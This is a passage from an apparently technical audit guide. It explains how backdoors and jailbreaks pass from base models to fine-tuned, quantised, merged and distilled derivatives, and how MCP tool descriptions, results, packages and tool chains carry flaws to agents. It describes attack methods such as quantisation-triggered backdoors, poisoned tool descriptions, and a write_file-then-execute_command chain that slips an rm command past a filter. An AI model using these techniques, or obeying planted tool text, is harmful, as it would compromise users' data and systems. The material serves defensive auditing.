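| Trigger chosen for initial strength (BadNet-CE) | 100% → 91% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 77% |
| Direct edit of the weights (BadEdit) | 69% → 48% | 53% → 54% | 49% → 53% |
| Trigger chosen to persist (P-Trojan) | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Fine-tuning removed the simple backdoor from one model and nearly removed it from another, but it had no effect on the backdoor the researchers had designed to persist. The same attack could also give very different results across models. BadNet-CE fell to 4% in one Qwen model but only to 91% in the other.

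Gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights, partly explain why a backdoor survives. If the push that improves the new task also strengthens the backdoor, more training on that task won't remove it. P-Trojan uses a trigger that makes these two pushes similar. Zhan and colleagues likewise found that a backdoor survived better if it was strong to begin with and its gradients were compatible with harmless training. When they prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to meet both conditions, the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning was 74% instead of 20%.

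Ordinary quality checks may not reveal an inherited backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that is triggered when the input is long enough. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, such inputs still made it leak its hidden instructions about 40% of the time. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model fine-tuned the same way.

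### Adapters and inherited jailbreaks

With a LoRA adapter, the weights that the model uses are:

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × B × A

W₀ is a grid of the base model's frozen weights. Training produces two much smaller grids, B and A, which together form a correction to W₀. The rank r sets their size, and α controls the strength of the correction. Whatever caused a weakness in the base model is still in W₀, so the weakness goes away only if the correction happens to counteract it.

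Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether fine-tuned models inherit their base models' susceptibility to jailbreaks. They fine-tuned each of eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, then developed jailbreak prompts without access to the fine-tuned models under attack. With a standard method, the share of prompts that worked on both the original model and its fine-tuned versions averaged between 9% and 40%, depending on the original. A method designed to find prompts that transfer raised those averages to between 63% and 89%.

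The second method worked on other kinds of derivative too. The averages below are for the eight models, all fine-tuned on the same set of general instructions:

| How the researchers made the derivative | Average share of jailbreaks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.1% |
| LoRA adapter | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then training on human preferences | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then 8-bit quantisation | 76.3% |
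| Fine-tuning, then 4-bit quantisation | 73.5% |

Training on human preferences, which is meant to make models safer as well as more helpful, reduced the average by only eight points. Using an adapter or quantising the model made almost no difference.

Some of these jailbreaks would have worked without any inheritance, because unrelated chat models share weaknesses. When Tan and colleagues developed prompts on one model and tried them on derivatives of another, the success rate was often above 60%. Prompts usually worked best on derivatives of the model used to develop them, but those developed on Qwen-7B worked better on a derivative of a DeepSeek model than on Qwen-7B's own. Without an unrelated model for comparison, an auditor could mistake a common weakness for an inherited one.

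Both the original and fine-tuned models refused nearly all harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, so testing with only those requests would have missed the problem.

### Quantisation

Quantisation usually rounds a model's weights only slightly, so a weakness that doesn't depend on fine differences between weights should survive it, along with the rest of the model's behaviour.

*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tests whether backdoors survive quantisation in models that process images as well as text. The researchers had AI agents plant the backdoors by editing the models' weights directly. In a content-moderation model edited by Claude Opus 5.5, the backdoor still worked every time after 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation, and almost all the model's other answers stayed the same. In several other models, quantisation disabled the backdoor but also made the model unusable; one classified every input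 as safe. The unedited models still worked after quantisation, so the edits must have made the weights more fragile. None of the edited models was both usable and free of its backdoor after quantisation.

Quantisation's effect on refusals is less predictable. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which quantisation strengthened refusals in some models and weakened them in others. The refusals a model was least sure about tended to fail first. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), two of five models became substantially less likely to refuse harmful medical requests at 4 bits, including Meditron-7B, whose refusal rate fell from 10.2% to 7.3%.

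A steady average can hide changes in individual answers. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives an example from a related technique, which rounds the model's working memory of a conversation instead of its weights. Rounding to 4 bits barely changed Mixtral-8x7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful requests, from 37.5% to 38.4%. But the model complied with 15.8% of the requests it had previously refused. By these figures, it stopped refusing about 19 requests and started refusing about 22 others.

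Quantisation can also activate a weakness that doesn't show in the original model. Different weights can round to the same value. For example, if the allowed values are 0.1 apart, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can use this to publish a model that behaves well until someone quantises it.

A weakness may appear only after a model is quantised. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two models that translate English into Ukrainian. In tests on artificial military messages, the full-precision models never swapped friendly and hostile forces, but after quantisation they did so at rates of up to 85%. The effect varied with the quantisation method, so the auditor has to test the exact file that the system loads, not just another quantised copy.

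### Merging

Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model. If W₀ stands for the base model's weights, and C and D for the changes that each developer made, averaging the two models gives:

W₀ + ½C + ½D

A weakness in the base model is still at full strength because both models contain W₀, but a backdoor that one developer introduced in D is now at half strength and may no longer work.

Experiments support the first point for simple backdoors. *BadJudge* (2025) explains that giving the poisoned model a small weight in the average, such as 0.5, dilutes the backdoor. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), merging reduced the success rate of a simple backdoor in Llama-3-8B from 100% to 0%, but it had almost no effect on a backdoor that the researchers designed to survive merging.

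According to *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), merged models with the same base stay similar enough to share weaknesses that come from it. This matters when a company uses several merged models from one family. The researchers exploited the similarity by searching for a single piece of text that would jailbreak the whole family. Checking only the fine-tuned parents for signs of tampering would miss such a weakness.

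Even thorough tests of every parent model may not be enough. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack that hides dormant components in models that are safe on their own. The merged models gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time.

### Distillation

A distilled model commonly trains on text that its teacher wrote or learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. The probabilities carry more information because they also show how likely the teacher was to choose the words it didn't use.

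De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled Llama 2 models containing six known kinds of backdoor. The backdoors' success rates ranged from 10% to 93% in the teachers but never exceeded 6% in the students, even though the students learned from the teachers' output probabilities. The triggers used rare words that hardly ever appeared in the distillation data, so the students had little chance to learn the triggers' effect. When the researchers built triggers from more common words, the success rate in students reached about 60%.

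*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of training using a similar trigger. The teachers refused 99% or 100% of requests that contained the trigger. The students trained on the teachers' responses to ordinary instructions, with no examples of the backdoor. The table shows how often the students refused when the trigger was present.

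| Student | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, same size as its teacher | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, smaller than its teacher | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B, same size as its teacher | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B, smaller than its teacher | 0.0% | 56.5% |

An auditor should therefore try to find out which method the student's developer used. A backdoor like this one probably didn't transfer if the student was trained on text, but the risk is much higher if it was trained on probabilities.

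A third method, on-policy distillation, has the student write its own answers while the teacher supplies probabilities for each word. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports that a student can inherit a backdoor this way without anyone giving it a malicious answer to copy. A backdoor can also pass between models with different designs. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) describes one that passed from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to InternVL2.5-4B, which processes images differently.

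Text can also carry traits unrelated to its subject. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, if a teacher model that strongly favours cats writes lists of numbers, a student model trained only on those lists may start naming cats as its favourite animal.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the teacher's bias slightly changes which digits it writes, and that the student can reproduce that pattern by adopting the bias.

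Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, they trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a LoRA adapter of rank 32 and the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in training and testing. The student's chance of mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Without that prompt, the chance was only 12.9%. The effect weakened at very low or high ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

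Subliminal learning gives auditors reason to record a distilled model's base as well as its teacher, and to test the model with the system prompt used in its training if the developer has published it. Test questions should also cover more than the teacher's known trait, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up related traits instead.

### Weaknesses that the parent didn't have

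A derivative can be less safe than its parent even if nobody tampered with either. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusal training without the developer intending it. One likely reason is that ordinary training examples show the model complying with every request.

The damage depends on the data and the amount of training. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models with a single pass through each dataset at a low learning rate, and the models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests. De Muri and colleagues found a larger effect when they distilled a clean teacher. The student models gave harmful answers to about 10% of the test requests after training on most of the datasets, but to about 20% after training on mathematics problems.

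Published derivatives vary more than those used in most experiments. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) drew its sample from about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face. The sample included models trained on harmful data and others whose makers had deliberately removed refusals.

However, a low refusal rate doesn't prove that fine-tuning removed a safeguard, because the model may never have had one. Meditron-7B and another medical model, BioMistral-7B, refused only 10.2% and 30.9% of harmful medical requests at full precision, but neither had received the instruction training that usually teaches a model to refuse. The auditor has to test the parent model to find out whether there was a safeguard to lose.

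Clarke and colleagues showed that harmless examples can activate poisoned training data that has little or no effect by itself. In their main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instructions. A new student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

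The same thing happened with other kinds of data:

| Behaviour when the trigger was present | Poisoned data only | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| A small image classifier misreads digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row shows the smallest effect but is the most worrying for safety. The poisoned examples showed the model cheating on minor tasks, under a prompt that told it only to pass the grading. The clean examples were its own ordinary answers under a normal prompt. After training on both, the model was more than twice as likely to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, but only under the prompt that encouraged cheating.

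Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In simplified form, it predicts the trait from two features, the task and the trigger, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

trait = a × task + b × trigger

If the task contributes a to the trait and the trigger contributes b, the poisoned examples show only that a + b = 1, because every one of them has the task, the trigger and the trait. Training on these examples alone tends to attribute the trait mostly to the task, so the trigger has little effect in other conversations. The clean examples have the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, so they show that a = 0 and therefore b = 1.

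This limits what an auditor can learn from examining datasets one at a time. A test model trained only on the poisoned lists would seem free of the weakness, as would one trained only on the clean lists. The auditor has to test a model trained on the full mixture, which in practice means the derivative itself. The students in these experiments trained on both kinds of data together, so the experiments don't show what would happen if one developer used the poisoned data and another added the clean data later.

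### Two changes in a row

Few tests follow a weakness through two successive changes to a model, and none of the studies described here follows one through more than two. Some models on Hugging Face have about 40 recorded generations of ancestors, so there is almost no direct evidence on whether weaknesses survive through long lineages.

Cui and colleagues then made a second change to their models by fine-tuning them again, this time on coding and mathematics with some of the film reviews mixed in. Zhan and colleagues also made a second change, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for solving software problems. The last column of the table shows the estimate an auditor would get by assuming that the second change had the same effect as the first and multiplying the two effects.

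| Model and backdoor | At release | After the first change | After the second | Estimate by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, BadNet-CE | 100% | 91% | 15% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadNet-CE | 100% | 4% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, BadNet-CE | 100% | 77% | 29% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, credential theft | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, credential theft | 100% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
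| Qwen3-Coder-30B, credential theft | 100% | 7% | 8% | 0.5% |

The estimates are far too high for two of the models and far too low for the other four. Multiplying can never predict an increase, but the backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B became more effective after the second change. (The rise from 7% to 8% in the largest model is too small to mean anything, since each figure comes from 100 tests.)

The second change may have little effect on a weakness that survived the first, and may even restore some of what the first weakened. In a separate test of P-Trojan, Cui and colleagues found that the backdoor's success rate after the second round was 67% without the film reviews and 100% with them. The reviews helped the model retain its original task, and the backdoor along with it.

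Multiplying is also wrong because a success rate measures how often one model misbehaves, while the probability on a dependency link is the chance that the derivative has the weakness at all. The backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model worked only 20% of the time, but it was still there, so the correct probability for that link is 1, not 0.2. To estimate the probability for untested derivatives, researchers would have to make many derivatives from flawed parents and count how many kept the weakness.

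Merging followed by fine-tuning gives equally uneven results. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tests a backdoor that activates when someone merges the model containing it. Fine-tuning the merged model generally brought the backdoor's success rate below 25%, but the rate stayed above 80% in models merged using the TIES method.

### A test for parent and derivative

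Since general rates are unreliable, an auditor who knows of a weakness in a parent model should test the derivative directly. The auditor runs the same test inputs on the parent, the derivative and an unrelated model.

1. **Choose the models.** Use the exact revision of the parent, and the derivative as the company deploys it, with its adapter, quantisation and system prompt. The unrelated model should be of similar size and ability but come from a different base model. For a distilled derivative, the teacher takes the parent's place.
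2. **Write the probes in advance.** Include inputs with the known trigger or jailbreak, the same inputs without it, and some questions about related behaviour. For refusals, *TamperBench* (2026) offers a benchmark for testing model safety after fine-tuning and tampering.
3. **Run every probe on every model.** Use the same settings, start a new conversation each time, and repeat each probe if the model's answers vary. Put the trigger in several positions. The backdoor that Zhan and colleagues planted in the 7-billion model worked 20% of the time with the trigger in a random position, but only 2% of the time at the first possible position.
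4. **Judge the answers by one rule.** The person or program that judges them shouldn't know which model gave which answer.
5. **Compare the models probe by probe.** The average alone could hide changes like those in Mixtral's refusals.

The pattern of failures suggests where the weakness came from:

| Parent | Derivative | Unrelated model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Passes | The derivative inherited the weakness |
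| Fails | Fails | Fails | The weakness is common, so the test doesn't show inheritance |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The change removed the weakness or made it too rare to detect |
| Passes | Fails | Passes | The change created or activated the weakness |

Suppose the auditor runs 100 probes containing the trigger on each of three models. The parent fails 80, the derivative 45 and an unrelated model 10. The derivative's failure rate is 35 percentage points higher than the unrelated model's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 46 points. If the derivative fails only three of the same probes when the trigger is removed, inheritance is the best explanation.

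If the unrelated model had failed 40 probes instead of 10, the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. The derivative would still be flawed and need attention, but the auditor would have less reason to suspect the parent's other derivatives in particular.

An even better control, if the auditor can get one, is a clean derivative, made by applying the same change to a version of the parent without the weakness. Mansurov and colleagues show why this is useful. They distilled a small Qwen model using lists of numbers from a teacher that had trained on questions from a science test. The student's score on the test rose from 26.3% to 29.8%, but a teacher without that training also raised the score, to 28.3%. Without this comparison, the whole rise could have been mistaken for inherited knowledge. The two students' scores differ by 1.5 points, or about three of the test's 198 questions.

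If a backdoor works only 2% of the time, 100 independent probes have a 13% chance of missing it, and 300 have a 0.2% chance. If the auditor doesn't know the trigger, the derivative's entry for that backdoor should stay "never checked", however many probes the derivative passes.

If the test shows that the derivative inherited the weakness, the auditor can set the probability on that link to 1 and recalculate which systems the weakness reaches. If the derivative passes, the auditor should lower the probability but not set it to 0. Later derivatives need their own tests, because a weakness that has almost disappeared can come back, as it did in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

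## Tracing flaws through plugins and agent tools

An agent can inherit a flaw from a tool's code, as any program can from a package. It can also inherit one from a tool's text, because the model reads each tool's description and results. Two tools that are harmless alone can become dangerous when an agent uses one after the other. A package list reveals only the flaws in code, so an auditor has to look for the others separately.

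### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPGuard*, describe the usual exchange between an AI application and an MCP server:

1. The application asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns each tool's name, description and accepted inputs.
3. The application adds this list to the model's context, the text the model works from.
4. When the model chooses a tool, it writes a structured request with the tool's name and inputs.
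5. The server checks the request, runs the matching code and returns the result.
6. The application adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

The model chooses tools from their descriptions and doesn't normally see their code. The descriptions are in the same context as the user's request and the results of earlier calls. In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) regard this as the protocol's basic weakness, because a model can't reliably tell data from instructions when both are written in ordinary language.

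### Three routes for a flaw

The most familiar route is a vulnerable library inside the tool server. An auditor can trace the path from agent to server to package as in any other software. Some of these libraries are part of MCP itself. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists two flaws in the protocol's development kits. CVE-2025-66414 left servers open to DNS rebinding, which lets a malicious web page contact a program on the user's own machine. CVE-2026-0621 let a crafted input tie up the server. A server built on an affected release can have these flaws even if its developer made no mistakes.

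Flaws can also enter through misleading text. Wang and colleagues cite an example from the security company Invariant Labs in which a tool called `get_fact_of_the_day` appeared to supply harmless trivia but sent the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number. Even a tool that works correctly can fetch a web page containing hidden instructions, which the model may then follow.

Hao and Tan measured how often such attacks succeed by testing four models on email, document and cryptocurrency tasks. Attacks succeeded in 22.6% of runs when they tampered with tool descriptions or input formats, 34.5% when they added a malicious server, and 38.7% when they hid instructions in an image. They counted an attack as successful only if they could confirm the harm in a log of the tool calls, because an agent's account of what it did can be wrong.

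Misleading text in one tool's description can also affect tools on other servers, because the model reads all the descriptions together. For example, a description might claim that the agent must run that tool before any other. A dependency graph contains no path between that tool and the other servers, because they don't depend on it.

The remaining route opens at run time, when an agent combines tools that are harmless on their own. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with two tools. `execute_command` runs commands but rejects dangerous ones, such as `rm`, which deletes files. `write_file` saves text to a file. An attacker who can steer the agent has it save a script containing `rm` with `write_file`, then run the script with `execute_command`. The command that runs the script doesn't contain `rm`, so `execute_command` accepts it.

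| Route | Where the flaw is | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable library | A package inside the tool server | Match the server's packages to advisories |
| Misleading text | A tool's description or results | Read the descriptions, and test the agent with hostile results |
| Run-time link | A combination of tools | Search a graph of possible links, and read logs of real runs |

### Searching for dangerous chains

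An ordinary call graph has no link between `write_file` and `execute_command`, because neither function calls the other. Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP to find combinations of tools like this. Between April and July 2025, they collected 17,972 listings from GitHub and four MCP marketplaces. After they removed invalid entries, servers without tools and duplicates, 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools remained.

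SCAN-MCP works in five steps:

1. It finds the code behind each tool. A language model proposes the match, and the program checks it against the source code. This failed for 9,654 tools (10.7%), which the analysis leaves out.
2. The language model labels what each tool takes in, such as untrusted text, and what it can do, such as write a file or run a command.
3. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether the first could supply something that the second uses, or set up a condition that the second needs. Each "yes" becomes a link in a graph.
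4. The program searches the graph for chains that could do harm.
5. The model drafts an attack for each candidate, with the inputs and the effect it expects, such as a new file. If the draft passes the program's checks, it becomes a report.

The search in step 4 is limited to chains that start with a tool that accepts untrusted input and end with one that can affect the server or the network. At least one link must carry data, no tool may appear twice, and a chain may have at most three links (four tools).

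The limit on sequence length keeps the search manageable. A server with 22 tools has 462 ordered pairs of tools. If every tool could feed every other, there would be 175,560 possible sequences of four tools and about 3.2 million of five. Real graphs are much sparser. In a sample of 100 servers, SCAN-MCP rejected 79% of the links it considered.

For the full set of servers, SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31.05%) concerned chains of tools. About half of the chain reports involved broken access control, such as a tool that could read files it shouldn't.

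To check the reports, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by marketplace and programming language, and tried each attack by hand in an isolated virtual machine.

| Type of report | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 130 | 105 | 81% |
| Chain of tools | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| All | 150 | 124 | 83% |

They also ran the last tool of each confirmed chain without the earlier steps. None of the 19 attacks worked that way, which is good evidence that the danger came from the combination of steps.

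In one confirmed case, a browser server had separate tools for opening a page, clicking and uploading a file. An agent could use them to open an attacker's page, click its upload button and send the attacker a private file from the user's computer. The developer first told the researchers this was outside the project's security scope, but fixed the upload tool about two weeks later.

None of the four other methods tested on the same 100 servers did as well on chains. Semgrep's scanner and two scanners made for AI tools reported no chains. A language model that only read the source code found six of the 19.

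### What the SCAN-MCP figures leave out

The 31.05% is a share of reports, so it doesn't mean that 31% of servers have a dangerous chain. One server can produce many reports, and several reports can describe the same problem. Zha and colleagues sorted similar reports into 25,511 groups, of which 6,848 (27%) concerned chains.

The sample better indicates how common the problem is. The 19 confirmed chains came from nine of the 100 servers, which gives an estimated share of about 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 16%. The true share is probably higher, because SCAN-MCP's filters discard some real flaws. Without the filters, the researchers confirmed 27 chains on the same servers and rejected 69 other reported chains.

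The sample is weak evidence about large servers, because none of its 20 chain reports came from servers with 50 or more tools, which accounted for 31% of the chain reports in the full set. Chains of more than four tools may also exist, since the search stops at four and a quarter of the chains in the full set reached that limit.

Each graph covers only one server, while an agent often uses several. If `write_file` and `execute_command` were on different servers, an agent connected to both could still combine them, but SCAN-MCP would not find the chain.

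SCAN-MCP also doesn't read the code of third-party libraries. It records only that a tool calls a library, so its reports don't show how many servers contain a package with a known flaw.

### Flawed packages in skills and tool servers

The best counts of flawed packages in agent tools come from skills, the bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent can install. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, examined all 48,682 skills that were on the public registry ClawHub in March 2026. They could determine exact package versions for 3,128 skills, and 1,555 of these (49.6%) used a version with a known flaw, close to the 49% that Ma and colleagues found among applications on Hugging Face. Those 1,555 skills are only 3.2% of the full set, because most skills declare no packages.

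Attackers could reach few of these flaws. The researchers checked by hand whether input from an agent could reach the vulnerable function, and it could in only 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%). In most cases the skill didn't import the flawed package when it ran. Mistakes in the skills' own code were easier to exploit. In a sandbox, 21 of 22 such flaws led to a successful attack, compared with none of 14 flaws in packages.

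Li and colleagues do not separate direct from transitive dependencies. Developers had specified the exact version in 22.8% of the flagged cases. The rest include both transitive packages from lock files and direct dependencies that developers listed without an exact version.

Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, come closer to measuring depth. They mapped the dependencies of 1.43 million skills from GitHub, including other skills and outside services such as MCP servers. Only 1.4% of the skills had a field for declaring dependencies, so the researchers' program also looked for them in instructions and scripts. On 500 hand-labelled skills, 92% of the dependencies the program reported were correct, and it found 98% of the real ones.

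About 72% of the links from skills to npm packages, and 73% of the links to PyPI packages, came through another skill. For example, the skill windows-95-web-designer declares no packages and lists only three other skills, but its full dependency graph contains 1,754 packages.

The researchers then searched for components that public security reports had named:

| Component | Skills that lead to it | Only through other dependencies | Share |
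|---|---|---|---|
| axios, an npm package that attackers compromised | 3,413 | 3,345 | 98% |
| Nx, another compromised npm package | 81 | 53 | 65% |
| The package that an attack on the coding agent Cline installed | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| MCP services with reported flaws or malicious code | 29 | 27 | 93% |

A check of direct dependencies would miss nearly all the skills that depend on axios. But the count matches packages by name, not version, and attackers compromise particular releases, so a skill that installs a clean release of axios isn't exposed. Jia and colleagues call these matches audit signals, not confirmed vulnerabilities. They also found skills whose instructions install packages without specifying an exact version, so a user could get a compromised release.

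These shares are based on depth from the skill. All the skill's packages are at depth two or more from an agent that has installed it, so a list of only what the agent's owner installed would include none of them.

None of these studies gives the share of MCP servers whose flawed packages are all transitive. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) counts the libraries that servers declare most often but doesn't identify which versions have flaws. *MCP-Eco* (2026) may make the calculation possible, because it records servers' declared dependencies and links many servers to the projects that use them. Someone would still have to resolve the transitive packages and match them to advisories.

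MCP servers are also harder to find than packages. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports that among repositories that configure MCP servers in a file, only 30.7% use the most common file name, `mcp.json`. A scanner that looks only for that name will miss most of these repositories.

### Incidents that reached agents indirectly

The malicious litellm release reached a developer's machine through an MCP server that the editor Cursor had started. Other recent cases took different paths.

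The npm package postmark-mcp was an MCP server that secretly collected its users' emails. After the security company Snyk had documented it, Jia and colleagues found that a skill called aegis-research-lab still referred to it. Other skills in the same repository depend on aegis-research-lab without naming the malicious server:

agent → another skill → aegis-research-lab → postmark-mcp

The 27 skills in the table that inherit a reported MCP service include cases like this one. This is a count of skills with a path to such a service, not of people who lost data.

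An attack on the German web host Mittwald caused confirmed harm. Mittwald ran an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts:

customer's AI assistant → Mittwald's MCP server → customer's hosting projects

An attacker found a flaw in Mittwald's server and read the session tokens of customers who used it. A session token proves that a user has already logged in, so the attacker didn't need passwords. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) cites Mittwald's own report that the attacker compromised 56 customer projects. Customers could not have found this flaw by scanning their own packages, because the server ran on Mittwald's side.

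Marketplaces can be intermediaries too. In autumn 2026, developers who installed the Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace could receive a malicious version. It sent details of the computer to the attacker and added a key that allowed remote logins, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). An auditor who recorded only the extension's name and publisher would have seen nothing wrong.

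Attackers have also targeted libraries for building agents. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) describes two malicious releases whose code ran as soon as Python started. An agent built on either release would have run that code before its model chose any tool.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

An agent can link only the tools it can use at run time, so a list of permitted tools limits the possible chains. Cutting that list from 40 tools to eight reduces the number of ordered pairs to consider from 1,560 to 56. The auditor should draw one graph for each agent, covering the permitted tools from all its servers.

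Suppose a support agent has five tools: `read_email`, `lookup_order`, `write_file`, `run_command` and `send_email`. Anyone can send it an email, so `read_email` is where hostile text enters. Running commands and sending email are the actions that could do harm. If the auditor judges that the agent could pass data along these links, there are three chains to worry about:

read_email → send_email

read_email → lookup_order → send_email

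read_email → write_file → run_command

The agent doesn't need `run_command` to answer customers, and removing it breaks the last chain. The auditor can probably remove `write_file` too. The agent does need `send_email`, so the auditor can't remove the other two chains. However, the email server can block messages to anyone except the customer who placed the order. An attacker could still influence the message's content, but couldn't have another customer's details sent to a new address.

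Software has to enforce these limits. An instruction such as "never email strangers" is only more text in the model's input, and hostile text may override it. Krakauer and Schaad divide enforcement between the tool servers and a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and all its servers. A tool server can check its own inputs, and a developer can test that the check works. Rules about combinations of tool calls belong in the gateway, because one server has no access to the agent's calls to the others. Neither the server checks nor the gateway can make the model reliably separate data from instructions.

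A list of permitted tools restricts an agent hardly at all if one of those tools is very general. Permission to run any Python program, for example, includes permission to read files, contact websites and start other programs. *Scanning the Harness* (2026), a study of coding-agent settings, found that 67 setups (2.5%) gave the agent unrestricted or nearly unrestricted command access.

The way an agent calls a tool can matter as much as the tool itself. Li and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, a command shell and 200 skills that their scanner had flagged. They planted a command in content the agent had to process, such as the name of a city. The agent ran the planted command in 97 cases. In almost all of these, the shell ran the command while preparing to start the skill, so the skill's own code made no difference.

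The researchers repeated those 97 cases, first with the shell and then with a tool that passes inputs to the skill as plain text. The attack worked again in 92 cases with the shell and in 10 with the replacement tool. All 10 of those skills had a confirmed flaw in their own code. Changing one tool therefore stopped most of the attacks without any repair to the skills. Newer models might refuse more of the planted commands, but the shell would treat any that got through in the same way as before.

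A list of permitted tools does not restrain a malicious library inside the server, because the library runs with the server's own access whether or not the agent ever calls a tool. To limit what the library can do, the team has to restrict which files the server can read, which credentials it holds and which computers it can contact.

These restrictions also help the auditor judge how serious an exposure is. Bhardwaj raises a flaw's severity for every skill that relies on a capability of the flawed skill. A flawed server that can only look up public exchange rates is less urgent than one that holds the password to a company's firewall.

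### Tools that change after approval

A tool server can change after an audit. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) studied the public MCP registry, which had 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address between versions, and 40.6% had changed silently, meaning that their description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes may be harmless, since even fixing a typo in a description counts. But 370 servers had moved their web address to a different host under the same registry name, and MCP doesn't alert applications already using a server to such a change.

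The registry doesn't store the definitions of individual tools, so a server's operator could rewrite a tool's description to mislead agents without changing the registry entry. Kraishan therefore could not count such changes.

Local servers can change too, even when the team has pinned their version. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Corelight found one server, pinned to a single release, that ran with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version. The launcher pinned the server but ignored the project's lock file, so it chose the dependency versions again whenever it rebuilt the environment. Corelight reviewed 35 servers and found that the recommended installation methods for 23 of them could let dependencies change in the same way.

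Corelight then installed five servers from lock files and turned off update checks. The team started them 457 times over two weeks, and their package lists never changed. But locking a server's packages also preserves any flaws in them. When the team locked one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Locked servers therefore need regular checks against new advisories.

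Agents can also add servers themselves. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents have installed abandoned MCP servers that appeared in their training data, including some with serious flaws that nobody is fixing. The auditor should compare the servers an agent uses with the approved list.

| What can change | How to detect it |
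|---|---|
| Packages under a local server | Compare the installed packages with the approved list at each start |
| Tool names, descriptions and inputs | Save the server's tool list and compare it at each connection |
| A remote server's address | Compare it with the approved address before connecting |
| Code behind a remote server | Repeat the tests, and watch the logs for new behaviour |

Software can make the first three comparisons and block a changed tool until someone reviews it. The last is harder, because the operator of a remote server can replace its code without changing any name, description or address. The auditor can ask the operator to announce changes, but should still repeat the tests on a schedule, and more often for tools that can spend money, run commands or read private data.

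## Reporting the result and repairing in order

The company with four deployed systems, S1 to S4, had nine exposures when the auditor assumed that every link passes a flaw on. Tests of function calls, models and tools can reduce that number. The auditor then has to put the repairs in order and work out who can make each one.

### The revised count

Suppose the tests give these results:

- S4 can't call the flawed code in loader.
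- S4's team has disabled files-tool, so http-lib no longer runs there.
- The other four code exposures stand.
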